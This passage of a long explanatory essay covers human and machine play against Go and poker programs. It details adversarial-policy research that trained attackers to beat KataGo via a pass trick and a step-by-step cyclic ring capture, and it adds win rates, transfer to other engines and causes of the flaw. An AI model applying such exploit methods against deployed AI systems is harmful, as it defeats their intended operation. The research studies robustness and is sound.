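But humans still won some even games, as Pelrine did with the cyclic attack. Professionals with the same access to the engine had missed that weakness for years. One likely reason is that studying KataGo's recommended moves teaches players to play more like KataGo, which leads to positions that the engine plays well.

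### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul in July 2026. He lost the first and won the other two.

The conditions favored Shin Jinseo, who played Black and started with two stones on the board. He had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not compute during his turns. These rules come from *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报. *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (Efimenko, 2026), an online course about the games, describes the handicap and extra time as an attempt to give both sides roughly equal chances.

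Neither 羊城晚报 nor the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports what hardware KataGo ran on during the match. On a high-end home computer, it could make at most about 55,000 visits in 20 seconds, far more than the 4,096 that made it superhuman in 2022.

Estimates of the two stones' value range from 17 to 19 points. 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), which draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap, gives Shin an 18.5-point lead and a 99% chance of winning at the start of the third game. That percentage applies only if both sides keep playing at the engine's level. People in the Go world thought even one win would be a success for Shin, because KataGo had beaten other professionals overwhelmingly at the same handicap.

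Shin lost the first game badly and then, according to 羊城晚报, gave up a riskier approach for a steadier one. In the second game he chose a long corner sequence known as Mi's flying dagger, after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. Such a sequence settles a large part of the board with moves players have already studied, which leaves the engine less room to catch up.

In a game of about 220 moves, Shin makes 110, so with an 18.5-point lead he can lose an average of about 0.17 points per move to KataGo before the lead is gone. He loses almost nothing on well-studied moves, so he can keep most of the lead for the middle of the game.

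Shin said the opening went to plan, but the pressure then grew and at one point he believed he would lose. He made himself calm down and found the right move. He won by 4.5 points after about four hours and 50 minutes. The game lasted 290 moves according to the Korean report *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), and 299 according to 羊城晚报. Before the match, Shin had hoped to win all three games, but after the first he thought even one win would be difficult.

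KataGo opened the third game differently. Shin had said beforehand that he would avoid fights and hold secure territory, and he largely did. His one major attack began at move 80 and gave him a large framework from the top of the board to the center, which he turned into territory. He checked the score repeatedly in the endgame and won by 11.5 points after 221 moves, as 권 reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026).

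PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* called Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine and others had already beaten it in even games with the cyclic attack. 천 claims only that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone handicap, which fits the record better.

The margins show that the gap is still large. If Shin started each game 18.5 points ahead, KataGo gained about 14 points on him in the second game and 7 in the third, so he would probably have lost both without the handicap stones. These figures are rough, because a player with a safe lead often gives up a few points to avoid risk, and an engine that is behind takes chances that can lose it more points.

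Shin adapted by changing his plan after a defeat, and the new plan worked twice. But the match had only three games, and if each had been an even bet, he would have had a 50% chance of winning at least two without learning anything. His plan also did not target any particular fault in KataGo. A player with a head start does well to simplify the game against any stronger opponent, as Navara did when he had an extra knight against Leela. The match shows that the best professional, given two stones and a generous clock, can beat KataGo at 20 seconds a move, but it is not evidence of a new weakness in the engine.

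### What professionals learned from the engines

Professionals began to revise their ideas during Lee's match, when Song said that players were reconsidering moves they had always regarded as bad. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured one later change using professional games from 1980 to 2026. They treated the groups of stones and the contested areas on the board as a network. To estimate how strongly two groups or areas were connected, they added a stone at a random empty point, used KataGo to estimate how the expected ownership of each shifted, and averaged over many trials. They then calculated a single number for the whole board, called tension, which is high when one move can affect many areas at once.

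Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high since. Professionals now leave more of the board unresolved than earlier generations did, and their games have come close to those of Leela Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo cannot be the only cause, because the rise began eight years before Lee's match, at about the time the first strong Monte Carlo programs appeared. Professionals have not simply copied where engines put their stones either, since they play slightly closer to the previous move than they used to, whereas the engines in a mixed computer tournament played farther from it.

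People still handle positions with unresolved fights less well than engines do. In balanced games, human error rates rose steadily through the late middle game as these fights accumulated, while the tournament engines' error rates stayed low. Shin's plan against KataGo fits this finding. He settled large areas early and avoided fights, which kept him out of the kind of position where professionals make the most mistakes.

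## How weak opponents beat superhuman Go engines

Shin Jin-seo needed two extra stones to beat KataGo in 2026. More than three years earlier, Pelrine gave a KataGo-based program nine extra stones and still won. He used the cyclic attack, which he had learned from games played by Wang and colleagues' attacking program.

### Training against one frozen opponent

During a game, the attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any player. During training, it could query KataGo's network but not see the weights, which stayed fixed.

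A program that played better Go than KataGo would have won without exposing any particular weakness. Wang and colleagues therefore tracked how much computing power the attacker used and checked whether players whom KataGo beats easily could beat the attacker.

The attacker learned only from games against KataGo. It trained only on its own turns in those games, so that it would not pick up KataGo's style. Its network started from random weights and was much smaller than KataGo's, with six blocks of layers compared with 40.

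The researchers also changed the tree search. An ordinary Monte Carlo tree search uses the program's own network to choose moves for both sides, which predicts poorly when the opponent plays very differently. Suppose a threat works unless KataGo answers at one point, and KataGo's policy picks that point 5% of the time. An ordinary search would find that reply and reject the threat. The modified search samples KataGo's replies from its actual policy, so the threat succeeds in about 95 of every 100 visits and gets a high value. The attacker still chooses its own moves with the PUCT formula.

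This prediction is exact only when KataGo plays without search, because a search may find a move that the policy misses. The attacker could instead run KataGo's whole search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree, but this multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits. Most of the experiments used the faster method and gave the attacker 600 visits per move. Against KataGo with a million visits, the attacker lost nine of 50 games, and Pelrine found that it had held a winning position in five of those nine. When the researchers let it simulate enough of KataGo's search, it found the winning move in all five. The published win rates may therefore understate how exploitable KataGo was.

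An attacker that starts with random weights loses every game to a strong engine and has little to learn from. KataGo's developers publish networks from every stage of its training, so the researchers first trained the attacker against an early, weak one and switched to a stronger one whenever the attacker won more than half its games. Once the attacker was beating the strongest network playing without search, they let KataGo search with two visits per move, then four, then eight, and continued up to 131,072. At these later stages, the attacker had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

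### The pass attack

The first attack this training produced depends on how computers score Go. A game ends when both players pass in turn. Human players then agree on which stones could not have survived and remove them. Under the computer rules KataGo used, most such stones stay on the board, and an empty area counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones.

The attacker takes one corner, leaves the rest of the board to KataGo, scatters a few stones there and then passes. If KataGo passes too, the game ends, and KataGo gets no points for the large areas that contain the attacker's stray stones. In a sample of 250 games without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247. On average, its network predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by 86.

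This attacker was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. Its win rate fell to 15% when KataGo searched with eight visits per move, and to zero with 32 or more.

*Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* acknowledges that the trick works only under computer rules, which led some Go players to doubt that it was a real weakness. However, KataGo had trained with those rules, and the researchers had switched off its optional settings for more human-like play, so it lost under the rules it was configured to use.

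Wang's team blocked the attack with a fixed rule. KataGo could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory it could never lose. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games. The rule barely affected KataGo's ordinary strength, but it created a new weakness. In some positions, whichever side moves first loses its stones, so a player should pass, but the rule forced KataGo to move. Another attacker learned to set up such positions and beat only the version with the rule.

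### The cyclic attack

The researchers then repeated the training against KataGo with the passing rule in place, and the new attacker learned a different method. The empty points next to a group of connected stones are called its liberties, and filling the last one captures the whole group. The cyclic attack uses this to capture a very large group:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones where KataGo can easily surround it. By normal standards, these stones are lost.
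2. KataGo surrounds them, and its own stones link up into a closed ring.
3. The attacker gradually places stones around the outside of the ring. KataGo, far ahead on the rest of the board, leaves many of these moves unanswered.
4. The attacker fills the ring's remaining liberties. KataGo could still save the ring by capturing some of the stones around it or by connecting it to another group, but it plays elsewhere.
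5. The attacker fills the last liberty and removes the entire ring from the board, which usually decides the game.

Pelrine analyzed one such game in detail. KataGo, with 1,600 visits per move, estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. The attacker set up the inner stones at move 20 and began surrounding the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring in simple ways that a person with a few months' experience might have found.

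In most of the games that the attacker won, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. Both wins and losses were lopsided because the attacker gives up most of the board to capture one group. In the sample games with 4,096 visits on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker won by 47 to 134 points and lost by 155 and 232.

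KataGo may not have detected the danger even in the games it won. Pelrine examined ten of those games and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. In four, the attacker could have captured the ring but made a mistake. In the other six, KataGo broke out, mostly with moves that a player far ahead might make anyway to tidy up the position.

### Win rates and transfer

The table gives Wang and colleagues' results for attackers using 600 visits per move. "With rule" means that KataGo had the passing rule.

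| Attack | Opponent | Opponent's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | KataGo | No search | 1,047 of 1,048 |
| Pass | KataGo with rule | No search | 0 of 1,000 |
| Cyclic | KataGo with rule | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Cyclic | KataGo with rule | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Cyclic | KataGo | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| Cyclic | KataGo | 1 million | 82% of 50 |
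| Cyclic | KataGo | 10 million | 72% of 50 |
| Cyclic | Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 | 8 of 132 (6.1%) |
| Cyclic | ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 5 of 142 (3.5%) |

The researchers estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at about 128 visits, so all the searching versions in the table were far stronger than any person in normal play. The figures for one million and ten million visits are less certain because each comes from only 50 games. The true rate at ten million could reasonably be between about 58% and 84%.

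Training the cyclic attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Giving the attacker more than 600 visits didn't help.

The attacker that scored low against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo had never played either engine and predicted their replies with KataGo's network. Even the best human players almost never beat the two engines, so even low scores show that both share the weakness. The scores don't measure how often an attacker trained against these engines would win.

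The cyclic attacker does badly against people. Tony Wang, the novice on the team, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points and beat the pass attacker by more than 250. The cyclic attacker also played over 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and it may have lost some games as a result.

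### Pelrine's wins

Pelrine was one level below the top amateur rank, according to the Financial Times. *Human games*, another page of the project's website, lists the results of his unaided games against several engines:

- He lost only one of his 15 even games on KGS against the KataGo-based program, JBXKata005. Even in that game he captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere.
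- He beat KataGo and Leela Zero with 100,000 visits per move each. The KataGo network was a newer one, probably at least as strong as the one the attacker had trained against.
- He won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits.

He also won every time he gave JBXKata005 a handicap of three, five or nine stones. A professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone. The handicap made the attack only slightly harder, because losing the ring outweighs an ordinary lead.

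Pelrine learned the idea behind his wins against KataGo and Leela Zero from a machine, but the engines answer differently from game to game, so he had to work out for himself how to get a ring of stones, surround it and keep enough of the rest of the board. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI* undersells this when it jokes that people can beat the machine if they obey another machine's orders. Still, his games are not evidence that a person could have found the idea by playing KataGo.

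David Wu, who created KataGo, had known since 2020 or 2021 that it misjudged rings. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum discussion started by RobertJasiek, he recalled finding the same errors when he tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and probably MiniGo, another open-source engine. Knowing this did not give him a way to win, because large rings hardly ever appear in normal games. The attacking program could make KataGo build one in nearly every game.

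Other amateurs learned from the attacker's games. In the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, one player captured a large group from a KataGo bot but still lost because they were too far behind elsewhere. A later post reported a win against a bot limited to 50 simulated continuations per move, which is probably too few to make KataGo superhuman.

People could copy this attack because it is a plan they can understand. In *go lives* (2026), Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz that KataGo probably has many other weaknesses and that this one became famous because it was easy to grasp. A program might find a winning method that depends on exact stone patterns no person could reproduce, which would still show that an engine is exploitable but wouldn't help a human opponent.

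### Why more search helped only partly

The attacker's win rate fell as KataGo's visits rose, but this alone does not show that search helps KataGo judge rings. The attacker also predicted KataGo's moves less accurately when KataGo searched more, and KataGo might build fewer rings when it has more visits. Pelrine therefore took ten games that KataGo had lost and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. The researchers then ran KataGo on these fixed positions with different numbers of visits.

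| Visits | Positions where KataGo chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search clearly helped in these positions, but they came from an early attacker trained against opponents that used at most 256 visits. The stronger attacker had also beaten KataGo when it used a million visits. In five positions taken from those games, KataGo still chose a losing move every time after a billion visits.

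The same network evaluates every position in the search and usually rates the ring as safe until it is captured, so searching more positions repeats the error, as it does with fortresses in chess. The search can detect that the ring is lost only by following a line of play to the capture or close to it, which is unlikely because the network rates every position along the way as good for KataGo.

A rough calculation shows that KataGo's search is more likely to miss a capture that takes more moves. Suppose the capture comes eight moves after KataGo's mistake, and the attacker makes four of those moves. If the search spends 5% of its visits on the right move at each of the attacker's turns, about six visits in a million reach the capture. A search of 4,096 visits will probably miss it, while a search of ten million will reach it about 60 times. If the capture takes only three moves, two of them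 the attacker's, about ten of the 4,096 visits reach it. These figures are only illustrative, because a real search would shift more visits to the line once it found the capture.

Midway through training, the attacker consistently beat KataGo without search by capturing large groups that KataGo could have saved until the last moment, but it won almost no games against KataGo with 4,096 visits of search. It later learned to make captures unavoidable more moves in advance. In a comparison of 25 wins by the early attacker with 25 by the final one against ten million visits, the average number of moves from KataGo's last chance to save the group to the capture rose from 6.4 to 8.4. More search made KataGo harder to exploit, but the attacker could train against that search and set up captures beyond its depth.

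### Why the network misjudges rings

Wu's explanation starts with KataGo's convolutional network. Each layer updates every point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbors, so information about a distant liberty has to travel from stone to stone, one layer at a time.

A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to keep a running total that passes from stone to stone, adding the liberties next to each one. This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, where the count stops at the ends, but a ring has no ends, so the count can go around more than once. If a ring has eight liberties, a count that goes around twice reaches 16, and the group looks much safer than it is. To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn. Small rings don't cause this problem because a few layers can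 take in the whole shape and such rings are very common.

Controlled changes to positions support this account. Wu compared positions in which KataGo's stones surrounded an enemy group, some where the stones formed a closed ring and some where they did not, and KataGo misjudged only those with the ring. Wang's team changed the color of one stone in a position from a real game, which broke the ring but changed the true score by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo then evaluated the position very differently. Inside the network, the change was clearest in a few channels, each of which holds one number for every point on the board. Training KataGo on ring positions later altered the same channels. These channels may only reflect an error made in earlier layers, so the findings do not show where the miscount begins.

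The second proposed cause is that rings are rare in training. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in fewer than one in 1,000 games. Among top professionals, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. A counting method that fails on rings still gives the right answer in more than 99.9% of games, so training does little to replace it. After KataGo's developers set a few tenths of a percent of its training games to start from ring positions, its evaluations of many such positions changed dramatically within two months, which shows that a convolutional network can learn at least part of what was missing.

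Wu's account needs both causes. The network's design makes the faulty method easier to learn, and self-play doesn't correct it because the games lack rings. Wu was over 70% confident that this is broadly right. When RobertJasiek asked how he could know what the network had learned, Wu replied, "Definitely it's not proven!"

A third possibility is that self-play prepares a program for only one style of opponent. Unlike the attacker, KataGo's copies do not give up most of the board to capture one group. This explanation has some support, because one of the oldest and weakest KataGo networks resisted an earlier version of the attack better than its successors did. Pelrine's analysis suggests that this network made many unnecessary defensive moves, some of which happened to save the group even though it did not see the trap. Stronger networks no longer wasted moves this way, which is usually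 an improvement.

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all combine convolutional networks with self-play, so their shared weakness does not show which cause matters most. A DeepMind team working at the same time as Wang's found a different exploit in a copy of AlphaZero, and Tseng and colleagues later used a new attack to beat a Go program built on another type of network. The ring error may well depend on convolution, but changing the network alone does not make a self-play program hard to exploit.

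### Whether the attack is only a curiosity

Morse finds such attacks "kind of boring". He thinks they exploit one version of KataGo, reveal little about Go, and amount to hunting for mistakes that any player would make. KataGo is clearly strong in ordinary play. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024) quotes Wu as calling strong Go engines "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases", and Adam Gleave, one of the researchers behind the attack, now prefers "typically superhuman".

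A commenter in the online discussion with Wu doubted that someone would really have beaten the chess champion Magnus Carlsen by querying a perfect simulation of him millions of times and training a program to find a flaw. The comparison is fair about access, since no human champion has to stay unchanged while an opponent runs a million practice games. KataGo's record against unaided people is impressive, because they studied it for three years before a machine found the method.

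Lasting dominance depends on how a program performs against opponents who have studied it, and KataGo's ordinary strength did not protect it once opponents knew how to attack it. The attack doesn't rely on luck or on repeating a memorized game. Pelrine used it against engines that the attacking program had never trained on. Once a machine has found a weakness, a person can use it to beat an engine in an ordinary game without a machine's help.

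Morse also expects each weakness to be short-lived, because developers can train KataGo on the positions it gets wrong. He says the obvious forms of the attack no longer work. The original attacker stopped winning after that training, but Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker that used a larger ring, and it won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network at 65,536 visits per move.

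## What a Nash equilibrium guarantees against any opponent

After each repair, KataGo was still vulnerable to some other attack. A program that played a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game would not have this weakness. Even against an opponent who knew its whole strategy in advance, it would earn on average at least the value of the game, which is what a player earns when both sides play perfectly. Few programs meet all the conditions for this guarantee.

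### The minimax theorem

Let u(x, y) be player 1's average payoff when player 1 uses strategy x and player 2 uses strategy y. Player 2 then gets −u(x, y). In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that

max over x of [min over y of u(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of u(x, y)].

On the left, player 1 commits to a strategy and player 2, who knows it, picks the most damaging reply. On the right, player 2 commits first. According to the theorem, going first is no disadvantage as long as players may choose at random. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who had to announce a single move in advance would always lose, but one who had to announce only probabilities could give each move one third and break even.

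Both sides of the equation equal the value of the game, v. If a strategy x* reaches the maximum on the left, its worst result is v, so u(x*, y) is at least v for every y. The left side already allows for an opponent who knows x* but can't predict which move the next random choice will produce.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves that a strategy in a two-player zero-sum game is part of a Nash equilibrium exactly when it has the best possible worst-case payoff. In an equilibrium, player 2's strategy is a best response to player 1's. Because the game is zero-sum, player 2's best result is player 1's worst, so player 1's equilibrium payoff is the least that strategy can earn. If another strategy had a better worst case, player 1 would gain by switching to it, so the original pair would not be an equilibrium. A game can have many equilibria, but they all have the same value,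 and a player can follow any of them without knowing which one the opponent has chosen.

The value of a game need not be zero. In two-player poker the dealer has an advantage, so a perfect player in the other seat loses a little on average. An equilibrium player is therefore sure of breaking even on average only if the players alternate seats.

### Exploitability and NashConv

For a strategy that falls short of equilibrium, the shortfall in its worst case measures the error. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the standard formulas, which in the notation above are:

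- Player 1's shortfall: δ₁ = v − min over y′ of u(x, y′)
- Player 2's shortfall: δ₂ = max over x′ of u(x′, y) − v
- NashConv = δ₁ + δ₂ = max over x′ of u(x′, y) − min over y′ of u(x, y′)
- Exploitability = NashConv / 2

The value v cancels in the third line, so researchers can calculate NashConv from the two best responses without knowing v. Some papers report the sum and others the average, as *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018) points out, so two published figures for the same strategy can differ by a factor of two.

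Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, so they average 0.1 points a round. Always playing rock averages 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always playing scissors averages 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Paper is therefore the best response, and the strategy's exploitability is 0.1. Against a player who chooses each move a third of the time, all three replies average zero, so that strategy's exploitability is zero.

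### Counterfactual regret minimization

Libratus computed its blueprint with a form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), as most strong poker programs do. Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues introduced the method in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. It works on information sets. An information set is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart, such as all the hands in which the player's own cards and the betting are the same but the opponent's cards differ. The program plays both sides:

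1. It starts by choosing every action with equal probability at every information set.
2. For each action at an information set, it calculates the average payoff if the player had tried to get there and then taken that action. It weights the result by how likely the cards and the opponent's play make that situation.
3. It subtracts the payoff of its current mix of actions and adds the difference to the action's running total of regret.
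4. In the next round, it plays each action in proportion to its positive regret. If the totals are −3 for folding, 2 for calling and 6 for raising, it calls a quarter of the time, raises three quarters of the time and never folds. If no total is positive, it chooses at random.
5. After many rounds, it returns each side's average strategy.

A player's overall regret is how much more they would have earned per round by always using the single strategy that turned out to be best in hindsight. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. The program can therefore reduce the regret at each information set independently, without comparing whole strategies, which are extremely numerous even in a tiny poker game. Their bound on overall regret is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so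 halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

Low regret on both sides implies low exploitability, and the proof is short. Let x̄ and ȳ be the two average strategies and ū player 1's average payoff over all the rounds. If neither player's average regret exceeds ε, then

max over x of u(x, ȳ) − ū ≤ ε, and ū − min over y of u(x̄, y) ≤ ε.

Adding the two inequalities cancels ū and gives NashConv ≤ 2ε, so the exploitability of the average strategies is at most ε. The ū terms cancel because one player's payoff is the negative of the other's, so this step fails in games that are not zero-sum.

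Self-play that only learns to beat the latest copy of itself lacks a Nash equilibrium's guarantee. In rock, paper, scissors, it would cycle from rock to paper to scissors, and each strategy would lose every round to the next. The average over a full cycle happens to be the equilibrium in this game, but *Search in Imperfect Information Games* constructs a small game with no hidden information in which even the average stays highly exploitable.

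CFR must store a number for every action at every information set, which rules out full-size Go. Its proof also assumes that players never forget what they have seen or done. Some poker programs break this assumption by forgetting earlier cards to save memory, and *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012) explains that the bound may then fail.

### Cepheus and limit hold'em

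Limit hold'em is Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes and a cap on raises. The two-player game has 3.19 × 10^14 decision points, few enough for a large computer cluster to handle without simplifying the game. In 2015 Bowling, Burch and colleagues reported in *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* that their program Cepheus had essentially solved it. They used CFR+, a faster variant of counterfactual regret minimization that resets negative regrets to zero, so an action is used again as soon as it starts to look good. The computation took 68.5 days on 200 machines.

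By exact calculation, the best response to Cepheus wins 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb. This measurement matters more than the theorem because Cepheus uses the final strategies from the computation, and the theorem covers only the average strategies.

"Essentially solved" meant that a lifetime of play could not reliably reveal the remaining error. Bowling and colleagues imagined someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, and always makes the best response. That is about 61 million hands. Luck moves the result of a single hand by about five big blinds (one standard deviation), so the smallest edge that would show up with 95% confidence is

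1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds, or just over 1 mbb.

Cepheus is below that threshold. The same calculation for the player who favors rock gives about 190 rounds, or perhaps 15 minutes of play.

Older programs had been much further from equilibrium than their results suggested. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in an extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, compared what several of them lose to a best response with what they lost to Cepheus, in mbb per hand:

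| Program | Loss to a best response | Loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2007 | 275.9 | 26.2 |
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

Polaris narrowly beat professional players in 2008, although a perfect counter-strategy would have won 235 milli-big-blinds (mbb) a hand from it. Professionals commonly aim to win 50 mbb a hand from a weaker opponent. The match was therefore weak evidence of how Polaris would have done against people with unlimited time to study it.

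Cepheus's developers put it online, where visitors could play against it and inspect its strategy. Over two years, people using 39,564 usernames played about 3.6 million hands and lost an average of 170 mbb a hand. The top fifth of the regular players lost 87 mbb a hand. Few of these visitors were probably experts, so the results are only modest evidence of lasting dominance. The exploitability figure is much stronger evidence because it covers every possible opponent.

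### Checkers and small Go boards

The guarantee can be stronger in games without hidden information or chance. These games have an optimal strategy that needs no randomness, so the guaranteed result holds every time the game is played. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw and produced a strategy that never loses with either color.

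To build the proof, the researchers worked backward from the end of the game, computing the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces. They also searched forward from the start until every line they needed reached one of those positions. The strategy needs only one good move in each position for its own side, so the proof could ignore most of the game's 5 × 10^20 positions. It must also have an answer to every legal move by the opponent, so no counter-strategy can leave the program without a good reply.

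Kharma and Schintke (2026) did the same for small Go boards in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*. To show that Black wins by exactly v points, their solver proves that Black still wins after giving White v − ½ extra points and that White wins with v + ½. It solved the 5×5 board, where Black can take all 25 points, in 16 minutes on six processor threads. It also found the values of 23 other boards under these rules, 11 of which nobody had solved under any rules. The largest have 30 intersections.

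The work grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. Kharma and Schintke estimate that a 6×6 board would take at least 50 days on one of their machines, and they consider it out of reach without a better method. At the same rate, a full 361-point board would need more than 10^100 times as much work as a 30-point board.

Full-size chess and Go engines have no such guarantee because nobody has computed an optimal strategy for either game, although one exists for both. The engines rely on estimated values, and nothing in their method limits how much an opponent can gain from an error such as KataGo's misjudgment of rings of stones.

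### Conditions on the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the strategy is an equilibrium of the exact game being played. On a 4×7 Go board, a small rule change can greatly affect the result. Earlier researchers used a simple form of Go's rule against endless recapturing, under which Black captures everything and wins by 28 points. Kharma and Schintke used superko, the stricter form common in computer Go, which forbids recreating any earlier position of the whole board. Under superko, Black wins by only 12. The previously published best line relied on a recapture that superko forbids. When they replayed that line under superko, White had a better reply to Black's 25th move, which cut Black's win to 3 points.

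Many poker programs, like Libratus, start from a simplified game. The one that Zinkevich and colleagues solved grouped similar hands and had about 57 million information sets. A best response that had to use the same groups could win only 2.2 mbb a hand from their strategy, but they warned that this figure didn't apply to opponents who could tell the grouped hands apart. In later measurements, the University of Alberta's 2007 competition program, also built with CFR, lost 298 mbb a hand to a best response in the full game. Part of such a loss comes from fitting the strategy too closely to the simplified game. CFR-BR used the same simplified game as Hyperborean 2011 but searched for the strategy with the lowest exploitability in the full game, which cut the loss from 106 to 37 mbb a hand.

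A program must also follow one strategy consistently. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* describes a program that runs an equilibrium-finding algorithm a little longer before each move and then plays the latest answer. Every answer is part of an equilibrium, but the program can still be highly exploitable because its moves may come from different equilibria and not form an equilibrium when combined.

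The guarantee applies to average results, and short poker matches depend mostly on luck. Over 100 hands, luck moves the total by about 50 big blinds. Someone who loses to Cepheus at 87 mbb a hand will lose, on average, fewer than nine big blinds over those 100 hands, and will finish ahead in more than 40% of such matches.

Finally, researchers have to measure the remaining error, because a strategy with exploitability ε is certain to earn only v − ε on average. They could calculate ε for limit hold'em, but no-limit hold'em is so large that they can only estimate it.

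### Games with more players or shared interests

The guarantee depends on the opponent's best result being the player's worst, which isn't the case when both players can lose at once. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right. But a driver who keeps left because that is an equilibrium strategy still crashes into one who keeps right.

Adding a third player causes the same problem even when the payoffs sum to zero. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a voting game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone scores zero. Otherwise the two in the majority get half a point each and the third player loses one. Everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing 1. But a player who chooses 0 loses a point every round if the other two choose 1.

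Randomizing doesn't solve this. A player who chooses 1 with probability p loses an average of p points per round against two opponents who choose 0, and 1 − p points against two who choose 1. The larger of these losses is always at least half a point, so no strategy guarantees breaking even. The two opponents can cause this loss without having agreed to work together.

Ge and colleagues proved that a player can be sure of an equal share in every symmetric game of this kind only if all the opponents use the same strategy and are limited in how they adapt. The player also has to learn what that strategy is. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium player can ignore the opponent's strategy.

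Equilibria are also harder to find with more players. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that the problem is PPAD-hard, so a fast general method probably doesn't exist. The paper defines exploitability in these games as the most any one player could gain by changing strategy alone. By that measure, everyone choosing 0 in the voting game has zero exploitability, but a player who keeps choosing 0 loses heavily when the other two switch.

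Equilibrium strategies can still do well in practice. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) describes an agent that beat a variety of realistic opponents with an exact equilibrium strategy. Brown and Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker with methods that are proven only for two players. These results depend on the opponents the programs faced.

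### Winning little from weak opponents

An equilibrium player will not lose on average, but it may not win either. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random with equal probability. This only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, although always playing paper would win every round. An equilibrium player profits only when opponents choose actions that do badly against the equilibrium, and rock, paper, scissors has no such actions. Poker has many, such as folding a pair of aces before the first bet, which is why Cepheus won steadily against the people who played it.

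Even in poker, an equilibrium strategy may win only a small part of what an opponent's mistakes make available. Cepheus won 18.9 mbb a hand from Hyperborean 2009, about 4% of what a best response would have won. The share was higher, about 30%, in Leduc poker, a toy game with six cards. There, Timbers and colleagues' near-equilibrium strategy won 0.72 a game from a weak learned program, and a best response would have won about 2.4. Similarly, the checkers proof contains everything needed to draw, but it doesn't always show how to win after the opponent blunders.

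A program may win more by moving from equilibrium toward a best response, but it then becomes exploitable. Against the player who favors rock, always playing paper wins 0.1 points a round on average, but it loses a full point a round once that player notices and switches to scissors. Brown and Sandholm say that, except in small games, the known methods of learning an opponent's habits need too many hands to compete with people. Pluribus therefore does not adapt to its opponents' tendencies.

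## Poker and Stratego programs against adapting experts

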